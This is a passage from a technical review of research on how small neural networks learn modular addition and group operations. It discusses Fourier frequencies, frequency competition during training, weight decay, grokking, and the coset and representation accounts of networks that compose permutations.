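with all sums taken modulo p. For p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the correct answer 2 gets the highest score, but 1 and 3 each get a bonus half as large. These extra peaks come from the squares u(a)² and u(b)², whose phase is twice the input phase and so matches the phase of w. With separate lists and independent phases, these terms average out.

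When the order of composition matters, each Fourier coefficient is a matrix. In this case, the convergence theorem also implies that the surviving matrices have rank 1 and that each is proportional to a product of the other two in a fixed order. In an experiment with a group of 21 elements, each of the 20 strongest neurons concentrated on one representation and its conjugate, and the second singular value of its matrices shrank towards zero relative to the first.

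A further experiment used the permutations of four objects, whose representations have different dimensions. Neurons settled on high-dimensional representations more often, even though low-dimensional ones allow a neuron to reach a higher energy. The paper attributes this to the starting weights, which give a high-dimensional representation more power because it has more coefficients. This supports the lottery account, since initial power predicted the winning representations better than maximum energy did.

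### Inputs that favour some frequencies

With one-hot inputs, every frequency has the same constant C. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the constants differ. It represents the number a by a fixed list x shifted by a places, and the network has to output x shifted by a + b places. One-hot encoding is the special case in which x is a single spike, which has equal power at every frequency.

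Each of the neuron's three lists acts on the task only through its overlap with shifted copies of x, which multiplies the list's coefficient at frequency k by a factor of magnitude |x̂(k)|. The constant C for frequency k in the small-weight equations therefore gains a factor of |x̂(k)|³. In an example with p = 20, where x consists of waves with amplitudes 10, 5 and 2.5, these cubed factors are in the ratio 64 : 8 : 1. If all three waves start equally small, the second would take 8 times as long to emerge as the first, and the third 64 times as long.

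Kunin and colleagues find that networks learn the frequencies in decreasing order of the encoding's coefficients. They describe training from very small weights as alternating between two steps. In the first, neurons with tiny weights independently turn towards whatever correlates best with the remaining error. Their directions change much faster than their sizes, so the loss stays nearly flat. The second step begins when one neuron becomes large enough to affect the output. This neuron and any that became large earlier then reduce the loss together, which changes the remaining error for the others. The loss therefore alternates between plateaus and sharp drops, and the network learns a new feature at each drop.

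The alternation approximates gradient flow. Kunin and colleagues prove that the two agree as the starting weights approach zero for diagonal linear networks, a much simpler class, but leave the general case unproven. *Sequential Group Composition* applies the same method to networks that combine a sequence of elements from a finite group. Two-layer networks again learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on the Fourier coefficients of the encoding.

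In these experiments the encoding settles which frequencies come first, much as the co-occurrence counts did for the months. With one-hot inputs, chance decides.

### Whether the proofs presuppose Fourier modes

Wang and colleagues object that *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* writes the weights in Fourier modes from the start, and so assumes that these modes are relevant to addition. They instead start from the three-way statistics of the training data and derive the modes as the common eigenvectors of the matrices formed from those statistics.

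Writing the weights in a particular basis doesn't by itself assume the conclusion, because the choice of basis doesn't affect how gradient descent moves them. In another basis the equations would be more complicated, but the neuron would still end up as a wave. The objection that the analysis assumes its conclusion is therefore weak against the convergence theorem, whose neurons start in random directions, but stronger against the phase-alignment theorem, where each neuron starts as a single wave.

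The data-first derivation also offers a way to predict features before training, by computing the matrices for a new table and looking for eigenvectors they share. This method needs the complete table, and it works only if the matrices have a common set of eigenvectors, which those of a random table generally don't.

Wang and colleagues tried the recipe on XOR, an operation on binary numbers that compares two numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they agree. They used the numbers 0 to 63, which have six binary digits. For two digits, the common eigenvectors are

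(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1).

For six digits there are 64 such lists of plus and minus ones, which together form the Hadamard basis. Each growing neuron is predicted to concentrate on one of them instead of on a sine or cosine wave.

As expected, more and more neurons in the experiment had over 70% of the power of their output weights on a single Hadamard list as training progressed, and the same list was dominant in u, v and w. These neurons also tended to have the largest weights.

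The same two-layer architecture learned square patterns when trained on the XOR table, so such networks don't always learn waves. This result doesn't distinguish the data-first account from the group-theoretic one, because XOR is the operation of a commutative group and the Hadamard lists are that group's characters. The convergence theorem also covers this group, but the theorems on uniform phases and rates don't, because they exclude groups with nontrivial real characters, and all of this group's characters are real.

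### Training on part of the table

Experiments usually leave out some of the pairs, so the equations for different frequencies no longer separate exactly. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect when a fraction ρ of the pairs is available and a fraction f of their labels is random. On average, the useful part of the gradient keeps its form and is multiplied by 1 − f, but the missing pairs and random labels add a random error.

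For squaring neurons with random weights, the useful part and the error bound both shrink in proportion to p^(−3/2) as p grows. Up to a constant factor, the bound puts the variance of the error at (1 − ρ + f)/ρ times that of the useful part. This ratio is 0.375 for 80% of the table with a tenth of the labels corrupted, and 2.3 for 30% of the table with correct labels, the share that Nanda and colleagues used. So the bound doesn't guarantee that a neuron with random weights starts off in the right direction. For activations with a linear term, such as GELU, the bound is even looser when the weights are small. In measurements, the approximate gradient was closer to the actual gradient than the bound guarantees, with cosine similarities of 0.9 or more.

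Once a neuron has become a wave, the error in its gradient is much less likely to disrupt it. The products v(b)w(a + b) add up instead of partly cancelling, so the useful part of the gradient is larger by a factor of about √p, while the error stays the same size. The useful part outweighs the error once ρp is large, that is, once the number of training pairs, ρp², is large compared with p.

Tian proves a precise version of this for a somewhat different account of training. The output weights first fit the labels using random hidden features, and each hidden neuron's weights then climb an energy function whose local maxima are the learned features. With a random training set of order p log p pairs, the single-frequency maxima survive with high probability, so a neuron can still settle on one. At p = 113, p log p is about 534, or 4% of the table, though the theorem leaves a constant factor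 unspecified. It also does not establish that a neuron starting from random weights reaches one of these maxima, and partial data may create new maxima that correspond to memorisation.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports an experiment at p = 23, with 75% of the pairs used for training and strong weight decay. By step 2,200 the network had memorised its training pairs, and one frequency already stood out in each neuron among smaller ones. Test accuracy was about 70%, but only because the network uses the same list for both inputs and so treats (a, b) and (b, a) alike. It got a held-out pair right if the swapped pair was in the training set, and wrong otherwise. Weight decay then removed the smaller frequencies, and accuracy on the remaining pairs rose. The frequencies had evidently begun competing during memorisation, long before the network generalised. No theorem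 yet covers the whole sequence, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* lists proving one as an open problem.

### ReLU neurons, attention and large starting weights

The frequencies separate because the neuron multiplies one entry of u by one entry of v. A ReLU also creates other products, including some that contain u(a) twice, and these can transfer power from frequency k to 2k or 3k without breaking the shift symmetry. The symmetry of the table therefore doesn't guarantee a separate equation for each frequency, which also depends on the form of the nonlinearity.

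*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* calculates this leakage for a ReLU neuron that already has one frequency. The push that a gradient step gives to the r-th multiple of that frequency falls off as 1/r². When the phases are aligned, the push at the main frequency increases the wave's amplitude without changing its phase. In the paper's experiments, the output weights picked up small amounts of the second and third multiples, while the input weights picked up only odd ones. The paper's proposition, however, allows only odd multiples in the output weights. Averaging the ReLU gradients directly for large p supports the experiments. There is still no proof that ReLU neurons starting from random weights settle on one frequency.

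Squaring seems to be a fair stand-in for what the finished ReLU network computes. In the paper's test at p = 23, replacing a trained network's ReLU with |x|, x², x⁴ or even x⁸, without changing the weights, left accuracy at 100%. Replacing it with x or x³ reduced accuracy to about 4%, the level of guessing. Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, the network evidently relies on the even part, |x|/2. Squaring is a less faithful model of training. Squaring networks often train unstably because a few neurons with well-aligned phases outgrow all the others, by the same square law that separates the frequencies within a neuron. ReLU networks produced the expected features more reliably.

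None of these theorems covers attention, so they don't apply to the transformer in which Nanda and colleagues discovered the waves. They also assume gradient flow, whereas many of the experiments use Adam or its variant AdamW. Because Adam is sensitive to rotations of the coordinates, it can mix frequencies that plain gradient descent would keep apart.

The argument depends on small starting weights. With large ones, the scores are no longer close to zero and the neurons influence one another from the first step. If the weights are large enough, Kunin and colleagues note, training enters the kernel regime, where features hardly change and frequencies don't compete. At intermediate weight sizes, a network may memorise first and develop waves later, and the small-weight equations can't predict when that happens.

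## How many frequencies trained networks keep, and which

The growth equations explain why a neuron ends up with one frequency, but a network has hundreds of neurons, which together could cover every frequency or share a few. The symmetry of the task permits either outcome, and experiments have produced both.

### Full and sparse spectra

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied had 433 single-frequency neurons and 56 available frequencies, but it relied on only five of those frequencies. If each neuron's frequency had been an independent random draw, all 56 would have occurred with a probability of about 98%. The neurons must therefore have influenced one another's frequencies or taken them from a common source.

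In networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, the neurons' frequencies look more like independent draws. The 500 squaring neurons in Morwani and colleagues' network covered all 35 frequencies at p = 71, and the 512 neurons of a network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* cover all 11 at p = 23. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports equally even coverage for a group of 15 elements, the pairs of remainders modulo 3 and 5.

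*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares how many frequencies different architectures learn. Networks with 1,024 neurons were trained on moduli n from 59 to 66, with the same learning rate, weight decay and share of training pairs. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, the networks learned about n/2 frequencies, which is nearly all of them. The number fell sharply when a second hidden layer was added, or when the one-hot inputs were replaced with a trainable embedding, a table that gives each number a list of 128 entries learned during training. Because the other settings stayed the same, this is good evidence that the architecture caused the difference.

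Networks can learn sparse spectra without attention. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, found that three to five frequencies survived in a network with a trainable embedding and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Abbott and Machta, in *Sparse spectra in learned representations of symmetries*, also report sparse spectra in networks much simpler than language models.

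| Source | Network | p | Frequencies used | Frequencies available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | One-hot inputs, one hidden layer | 71 | 35 | 35 |
| *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* | One-hot inputs, one hidden layer | 23 | 11 | 11 |
| Ding and colleagues | Trainable embedding, two hidden layers | 59 | 3 to 5 | 29 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Trainable embedding, one-layer transformer | 113 | 5 | 56 |

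McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the number of frequencies drops. One plausible reason is that all neurons read the same embedding, so a frequency that is weak there is weak for every neuron. Weight decay may add to the effect. With one-hot inputs, it penalises the total squared length of the input weights, regardless of how many frequencies share it. With an embedding, the input weights are a product of two matrices, and the smallest possible penalty is proportional to the sum of the product's singular values, which measure its strength in independent directions. Each frequency takes up two directions, so spreading the same squared length evenly over F frequencies instead of one multiplies this minimum penalty by √F.

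The experiments of Ding and colleagues fit this calculation, though it is not from the papers. Without weight decay, the network kept all frequencies and failed to generalise. The number it kept fell gradually as they increased the decay, and rose when they enlarged the embedding from 16 to 128 entries per number or raised p.

### Why a few frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues also ask how many frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin. They model the scores with the usual sum of cosines, using m frequencies drawn at random and weighted equally. A wrong answer scores close to the correct one only if nearly all its cosines are close to 1. The probability of this shrinks exponentially as m grows, and there are only p − 1 wrong answers, so a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough.

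In their theorem, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = 1/2 and δ = 0.156, this reduces to m > ln p, which is 4.1 at p = 59 and 4.7 at p = 113. The proof replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is a poor approximation away from the peak. A standard Chernoff bound gives nearly the same result without this approximation. At p = 113, five random frequencies achieve this margin with a probability of at least 52%.

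The number of frequencies must also grow at least logarithmically with p if the margin is to stay a fixed share of the correct score. By a theorem of Dirichlet, any m waves have a nonzero shift at which each is within about p^(−1/m) of a complete cycle. With too few frequencies, the wrong answer at that shift therefore scores nearly as high as the correct one. At p = 113, for any two frequencies, some wrong answer gets at least 81% of the correct score.

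McCracken and colleagues compare this with the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. A remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and a wave does this approximately. At p = 67, for example, a wave of frequency 11 has nearly the same value at numbers six apart, because 11 · 6 = 66 is one less than 67. Several waves with different spacings together identify one answer.

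The agreement with the observed counts of three to five is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on the choice of δ. Requiring a margin of half the correct score, with ρ still at 1/2, raises the theorem's number at p = 113 from 4.7 to 11.3. The theorem also gives only a number of frequencies that is enough, which doesn't explain why training stops at that number, and the one-hot networks keep far more.

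As a test, McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in feedforward networks with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and in transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts well. But they also changed the learning rate, batch size and weight decay with the modulus. In the feedforward networks, weight decay fell from 0.005 at the smallest modulus to 0.0000005 at the largest. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, networks kept more frequencies when weight decay was weaker, so the weaker decay at larger moduli may account for part of the growth in the number of frequencies.

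McCracken and colleagues found single-frequency networks, which therefore have a tiny margin, only at the edge of their range of training settings. Ding and colleagues never obtained one.

### Which frequencies survive

For prime p, symmetry gives every nonzero frequency the same chance of surviving training across seeds, but in any single run the initial weights favor some frequencies over others. Ding and colleagues tested this at p = 59 by fixing the initial embedding and varying the other initial weights and the training set. Over ten embeddings with 50 runs each, the correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85.

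They then changed the strength of one frequency in the initial embedding and left the rest alone. That frequency survived nearly every time when it was much stronger than the others and rarely when it was much weaker, which shows that initial strength affects survival. But initial strength doesn't decide the outcome alone. When they started with two strong frequencies and set all the others almost to zero, the strongest always survived, but training sometimes revived one of the near-zero frequencies.

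The evidence about the initial gradient is only correlational. Ding and colleagues measured how much each frequency's strength changed in the first few steps, and frequencies that shrank less survived more often. A linear classifier using initial strength and gradient separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But only three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, so predicting that none do would be right for 83% to 90% of them. The classifier hardly improves on that unless its data contained a larger share of survivors.

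Ding and colleagues also restricted the initial embedding to one or two frequencies. When the network started with only the strongest frequency from an earlier run, other frequencies reappeared and it ended with four. When it started with the two strongest, it learned the task using only those two. It had difficulty learning with two randomly chosen frequencies and ended with at least three. The researchers conclude that the surviving frequencies are not arbitrary.

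Which frequencies a network keeps may depend on how well they complement each other as well as on their initial strength. For p = 59, direct calculation gives the following smallest margins when the chosen cosines have equal weight.

| Frequencies | Smallest margin, as a share of the correct score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 1 and 2 | 1.4% |
| 1 and 9 | 17% |

The pair {1, 9} has a much larger margin than {1, 2}, although frequencies 2 and 9 are equivalent on their own. Multiplying all the numbers by a constant leaves the margin unchanged, so it can't turn one pair into the other. The symmetry of the task therefore allows training to favour well-spaced pairs, but Ding and colleagues didn't test whether training does so.

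Wang and colleagues found that frequencies develop almost separately in networks with a squaring activation, using equations that describe training while the weights are small. Ding and colleagues studied the shared embedding and fitted equations in which the growth of each frequency depends on the strengths of all the others. Some pairs of frequencies appeared to help each other, and others appeared to compete. The equations have 870 coefficients for 29 frequencies, so a close fit is weak evidence that these interactions are real, but a version with most coefficients set to zero also followed the training paths reasonably well. Ding and colleagues didn't test the interactions by changing one frequency to see how another responded.

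For composite moduli, the frequencies are not all equivalent. Modulo 66, only multiplication by numbers that share no factor with 66 preserves the table, and it never changes the greatest common divisor of a frequency and 66, so it can't turn frequency 11 into frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks at this modulus and found that frequencies sharing a factor with 66 occurred more often. A wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it groups them by their remainder modulo 6. At a prime modulus, such a preference would conflict with the symmetry.

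### The order of the examples

The training procedure can also break the tie between frequencies. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on 0.3% of the pairs at p = 9973 and varied only the order of the examples. Networks trained with two orderings that were the same in every epoch reached 99.5% accuracy on test pairs, after 487 and 659 epochs. With the usual random reshuffling, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. Another ordering, designed to work against learning, prevented it entirely.

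Memorisation combined with treating (a, b) and (b, a) alike could explain the score of 0.30%, even though it is 30 times the level of guessing. About 0.3% of held-out pairs have their swapped partner in the training set, so a network that did both, as the one at p = 23 did, would score about the same without having begun to learn addition.

The training set contains about 298,000 pairs. That is roughly three times p log p, the order of magnitude at which single-frequency solutions survive in Tian's theorem, so the set is not far too small. The fixed orders helped a surprising amount.

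One of the successful orderings arranged the examples with a stride of 99, and the leading frequency in the trained network was 101. This frequency fits the stride because a wave of frequency 101 repeats every 9973/101 ≈ 98.7 numbers, so it barely changes over a step of 99. A fixed random order led to other frequencies. LeDoux reports that the structured order produced the same leading frequency for every seed tested, whatever the initial weights and training pairs.

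Even a few seeds are informative here, because two runs would agree by chance once in 4,986 times if all 4,986 nonzero frequencies were equally likely. The accuracy comparison has no such baseline, so it depends more on repeated runs.

LeDoux attributes the effect to the way successive training steps interact. A step on one batch of examples moves the weights, which changes the gradient on the next batch. With random reshuffling, these changes point in varying directions and largely cancel, whereas a fixed order lets them accumulate. LeDoux measured the order-dependent part of the gradient at about 85% of the total gradient norm in every ordering, including random reshuffling. The size of this part therefore can't explain why only some orders work, so LeDoux's explanation depends on whether its contributions point in a consistent direction.

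The result is consistent with the symmetry of addition. Multiplying every number by 2 leaves the table unchanged but turns a stride of 99 into a stride of 198, so the ordered training run lacks a symmetry that the table has. The symmetry still relates different runs. If every number in the ordered training sequence were doubled, including the answers, the leading frequency should change from 101 to 101/2 modulo 9973, which is 4936 up to sign. Checking this prediction would test the explanation directly, assuming that the architecture and optimiser treat all numbers alike. The unequal input encodings studied by Kunin and colleagues also break the symmetry between frequencies, but through the inputs themselves instead of their order.

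### The learning rule

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons at p = 31. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger gradients than others. They modified the update rule to give the gradients of all neurons in the first hidden layer the same length while keeping their directions.

To measure how many neurons a network uses, Sager and colleagues calculate

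(Σ_j a_j)² / Σ_j a_j²,

where a_j is the length of neuron j's outgoing weights. If a certain number of neurons have equal outgoing weights and the rest have none, the formula gives that number. Ordinary backpropagation with the Adam optimiser produced an effective count of 154, and the modified rule 254, averaged over three seeds. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Both kinds of network used the same Fourier method of addition.

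The effective count does not directly measure the number of frequencies, since 154 neurons could all share one frequency. Sager and colleagues report separately that the modified network spread its dependence over more frequencies. With so few seeds, the direction of that difference is more reliable than its exact size.

They traced the effect on neurons to weight decay. A neuron drops out of use when its gradient is small compared with the decay term in its update. On a scale where 1 means all neurons are used equally, ordinary training scored 0.606, and equalising the gradients raised this to 0.993. Rescaling only each neuron's weight decay also gave 0.993. Equalising the gradients while keeping each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay fixed gave 0.574. These comparisons used five seeds each and isolate the cause well.

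The modified rule, like ordinary training, treats the numbers 0 to p − 1 alike, because relabelling them doesn't change the length of a gradient. The size of the resulting circuit therefore depends on how training treats the neurons, which the symmetry of addition doesn't restrict.

### Periodic and memorising neurons together

Networks can learn periodic weights even when wrong training labels break the shift symmetry of the data. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks with 500 squaring neurons on half of the addition table modulo 97, with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without explicit regularisation, the networks learned nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and still answered nearly all held-out pairs correctly.

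Doshi and colleagues measured how periodic each neuron was by squaring each Fourier mode's share of the neuron's power and adding up the squares. The distribution had two peaks, one for neurons with concentrated power and one for neurons with spread-out power. Removing neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, lowered accuracy on the corrupted labels, while accuracy on held-out pairs remained high. Starting with the most periodic had the opposite effect. The periodic neurons therefore did the addition, and the others stored the corrupted labels.

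By contrast, Wang and colleagues' network, trained without weight decay, fitted corrupted labels and got no held-out pairs right. The set-ups differ in several ways, including Doshi and colleagues' use of a squared-error loss, but neither experiment isolates the reason for the different results.

Regularisation made the network rely less on memorising neurons. With a weight decay of 15, the network did not fit the corrupted labels. It matched about 65% of the training labels and got all the held-out pairs right, and almost all its neurons were periodic. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's activity and multiplies it by a trainable factor, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their influence. At a weight decay of 20, the network first learned addition and then lost it as its weights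 shrank towards zero.

Transformers and deeper ReLU networks also became more periodic with stronger weight decay, though Doshi and colleagues used only three seeds for these experiments. Dropout worked less well in these networks and mostly prevented them from learning either the rule or the exceptions.

### Measuring symmetry without counting frequencies

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) measures how much hidden neurons' activity depends on the sum a + b alone. It averages each neuron's activity over the p pairs with the same sum and defines the Fourier fraction as the share of the neurons' total variance that remains. This fraction equals 1 if every neuron's activity depends only on the sum.

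Averaging over pairs with the same sum is the same as averaging over the moves (a, b) → (a + s, b − s), so the Fourier fraction measures invariance under those moves. Despite its name, it doesn't measure how concentrated a neuron's power is in particular frequencies. A neuron that is active only when a + b equals 7 has a Fourier fraction of 1, yet its power is spread evenly over all nonzero frequencies.

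Even with perfect Fourier weights, a network can have a much lower fraction. When a squaring neuron adds two waves of the same frequency, its output contains waves in a + b, a − b, 2a and 2b, which account for 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the variance. The fraction is therefore only 0.4 even for the maximum-margin network.

In their main experiment, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 ReLU networks with one hidden layer at p = 31, each with new initial weights and a new training set. They chose updates 4,500 to 12,000 as their test window before starting these runs. Throughout the window, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Meanwhile the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, and accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

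To check the features, they repeatedly fitted a separate set of output weights to the training pairs. These weights reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. So the hidden features were good enough for addition well before the network's own output weights made full use of them.

The training method is unusual because each update, apart from weight decay, has a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving while the loss stays nearly constant. In one-block transformers trained with the same kind of update at p = 89 and p = 113, held-out accuracy approached 100% while the training loss rose.

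Two theorems show that these changes can occur together in networks with one hidden layer. The first applies to every prime p ≥ 101, given a sufficiently wide network and a specially arranged training set of nearly half the table. The loss stays within 0.0201 of log p, the value for uniform guessing, and the network still answers every training pair correctly. The Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998, and accuracy on held-out pairs goes from 0 to 100%. The second theorem covers random training sets for large primes and holds with probability at least 1 − 2/√p. In this case the loss stays within 5% of a chosen level, which can be arbitrarily low, and the Fourier fraction increases at every update. Both theorems start from specially constructed weights, and Kumar and Sankaranarayanan don't prove that training from random weights ever reaches them.

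## Whether the explanation carries over to other groups

If networks learn waves because waves are the irreducible representations of Z_p, networks trained on a different group should learn features based on that group's irreducible representations. This prediction has already held for XOR, where networks learned lists of plus and minus ones, the characters of its group. Two further tests are multiplication modulo p, which uses a cyclic group whose elements come in an unfamiliar order, and permutations, which form groups where the order of operations matters.

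### Multiplication modulo p

Discrete logarithms turn multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo p into addition modulo p − 1. Modulo 7, the powers of the generator 3 with exponents 0 to 5 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so the logarithms of 4 and 5 are 4 and 5. These add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6. Modulo 7, 3³ is 6, which agrees with 4 · 5 = 20 = 6.

The predicted features are therefore waves in the logarithm. At frequency 1, the cosine has these values:

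| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Cosine | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The bottom row looks irregular, but sorted by logarithm it reads 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, which is one full period.

For large p, such a wave would not stand out in an ordinary Fourier transform. By a classical result on Gauss sums, no ordinary frequency can hold more than twice the average share of the wave's power, a limit of 4.2% at p = 97. The theory therefore predicts that power will be strongly concentrated after relabelling but hardly at all before it.

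The kernel machine of Mallinar and colleagues behaved this way, since its feature matrix for multiplication showed stripes only after sorting by logarithm. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, reports a related result for two-layer transformers trained on half of the multiplication table modulo 97. Xu studied how the weights changed during training rather than the weights themselves, and used 20 successive updates to the attention weights to find the directions in which they were moving most. Xu then shifted the weights slightly along one of these directions, measured how much the network's internal activity changed for each pair (a, b), and averaged these changes over pairs with the same product. The Fourier concentration is the share of the resulting signal's power at its strongest frequency.

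With the products in their usual order, the leading direction had a concentration of 0.054. Reordering them by logarithm to base 5 raised it to 0.32, a 5.9-fold gain. The average gain over the three leading directions was 2.7-fold. These directions peaked at scattered frequencies before the reordering, and all peaked at frequency 29 afterwards. As a control, Xu applied the same reordering to a network trained on addition, and its concentration fell to 0.2 to 0.3 times its original value.

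Both orderings group the same pairs together, so the gain comes almost entirely from the order. The exception is the product 0, which has no logarithm. If the network responds unusually to pairs that contain 0, this value would spread power over all frequencies in the usual order and exaggerate the gain, but it couldn't create the shared peak at frequency 29. The reported spectra come from one seed, and even after relabelling, two-thirds of the leading direction's power lies at other frequencies.

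Two of Xu's other tasks, subtraction and a² + b², fit the theory less well. Subtraction has the same group structure as addition, because replacing b with −b turns one into the other. But its three leading directions peaked at three different frequencies and were no more concentrated than weaker directions. For a² + b², one would expect waves in the squares of the inputs, because the table has a Fourier expansion in products of χ_k(a²), χ_k(b²) and χ_k(−c). Xu found no dominant frequency after grouping pairs by a² + b², or in four other bases. These results may be due to the indirect measure, since a direction of change need not have the same spectrum as the finished weights.

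### Matrix products and traces

The permutations of five objects form a group, S5, with 120 elements. Apart from the trivial one, its irreducible representations have dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The one-dimensional sign representation gives 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The standard representation assigns to each permutation the 4 × 4 matrix that rearranges five equally spaced vectors in four-dimensional space in the same way.

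Chughtai and colleagues propose that networks compose permutations by multiplying such matrices. Write ab for the permutation that applies b first and then a. The network converts a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate answer c the score

tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, so no wrong answer can score higher than c = ab. For a nonzero frequency of Z_p, ρ rotates a plane and the score is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), as in modular addition. For the standard representation of S5, the trace is the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The score therefore counts the objects that c and ab send to the same place, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4 and every other answer at most 2.

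Chughtai and colleagues' main network had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. Of these, 119 used the standard representation, 7 used the sign representation and 2 were inactive. The traces of these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. They could also recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons' activity almost exactly. When they removed the part of the activity that corresponds to ρ(ab) in the standard representation, the loss rose from 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that uniform guessing would give. They found the same kind of structure for seven groups, in both feedforward networks and transformers.

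### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on S5 and 100 on S6, the groups of permutations of five and six objects. They concluded that the networks don't multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the one-dimensional sign representation.

Their alternative uses cosets. A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group under the same operation, and multiplying all its elements by one fixed element of the group gives a coset. In S5, the 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup. Multiplying them on the left by different permutations gives five cosets, each containing the permutations that send object 1 to a particular place. Multiplying on the right also gives five cosets, each containing the permutations that send a particular object to place 1.

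A neuron can use cosets to test whether ab sends object j to place i. This happens when b sends j to some place m and a moves whatever is at m to i. The five places could have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron's weight for a is then the value of the place whose object a moves to i, and its weight for b is minus the value of the place where b sends j. The two weights cancel exactly when these places are the same. If the neuron is active, ab can't send j to i, and the output weights lower the scores of all answers that send j to i. The ReLU outputs zero for negative sums too, so other neurons have to cover those cases. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of i and j, and together they identify the permutation.

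Stander and colleagues measured how much each neuron's input weights vary within the cosets of a subgroup, relative to their total variance. For more than 99.2% of neurons, some subgroup gave a ratio below 1, and for most of these the ratio was below a millionth. Deleting the neurons that failed this criterion left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S5. The output weights of neurons that used the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The average correlation was about zero for neurons that used different but related subgroups, such as those fixing object 1 and object 2, even though such neurons often share an irreducible representation. This favours the coset over the irreducible representation as the unit of computation.

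Stander and colleagues also tested the coset account's predictions by changing the trained networks. Swapping the input weights for a and b reduced accuracy to 1%. Reversing the sign of one set reduced it to 0%, but reversing both had no effect. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss, which they say the matrix account doesn't predict.

The absolute-value test is weaker evidence for cosets than it appears, because the modular-addition network at p = 23 also kept its accuracy under that replacement. Z_23 has no subgroups except {0} and the whole group, so it has no useful cosets. At best, such networks have what McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets, sets of evenly spaced numbers on which a wave is nearly constant.

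### Where the two accounts meet

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, examined 100 more networks trained on S5. In all of them, the neurons' weights both stayed within one irreducible representation and were constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that a list of weights with both properties has the form

u(x) = qᵀρ(x)r,

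where q is a fixed vector and r belongs to a finite set of vectors that the representation merely rearranges. For the standard representation, the smallest such set consists of the five equally spaced vectors. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example are the inner products of one vector q with these five.

A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, all with the same q. Up to scale, the output weight of the neuron for i and j is −1 for answers that send j to i and 1/4 for all others. Adding up the neurons by direct calculation shows why the circuit works. Every candidate answer can be written as c = agb for exactly one permutation g, and g is the identity for the correct answer. The score of c is then

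constant − (5/4) Σ_m max(0, value of place g(m) − value of place m).

The sum adds up all the moves that g makes to places of higher value. Every permutation except the identity makes at least one such move, so only the correct answer has no penalty.

The score depends only on g, so the whole network has the symmetry of the composition table. Composing a with another permutation on the left, or b on the right, changes the scores in the same way it changes the correct answer. In Z_p, a network with exactly symmetric weights needs p² shifted copies of each neuron. Here each list of weights takes only five values, so 25 copies are enough, and 128 neurons are more than sufficient.

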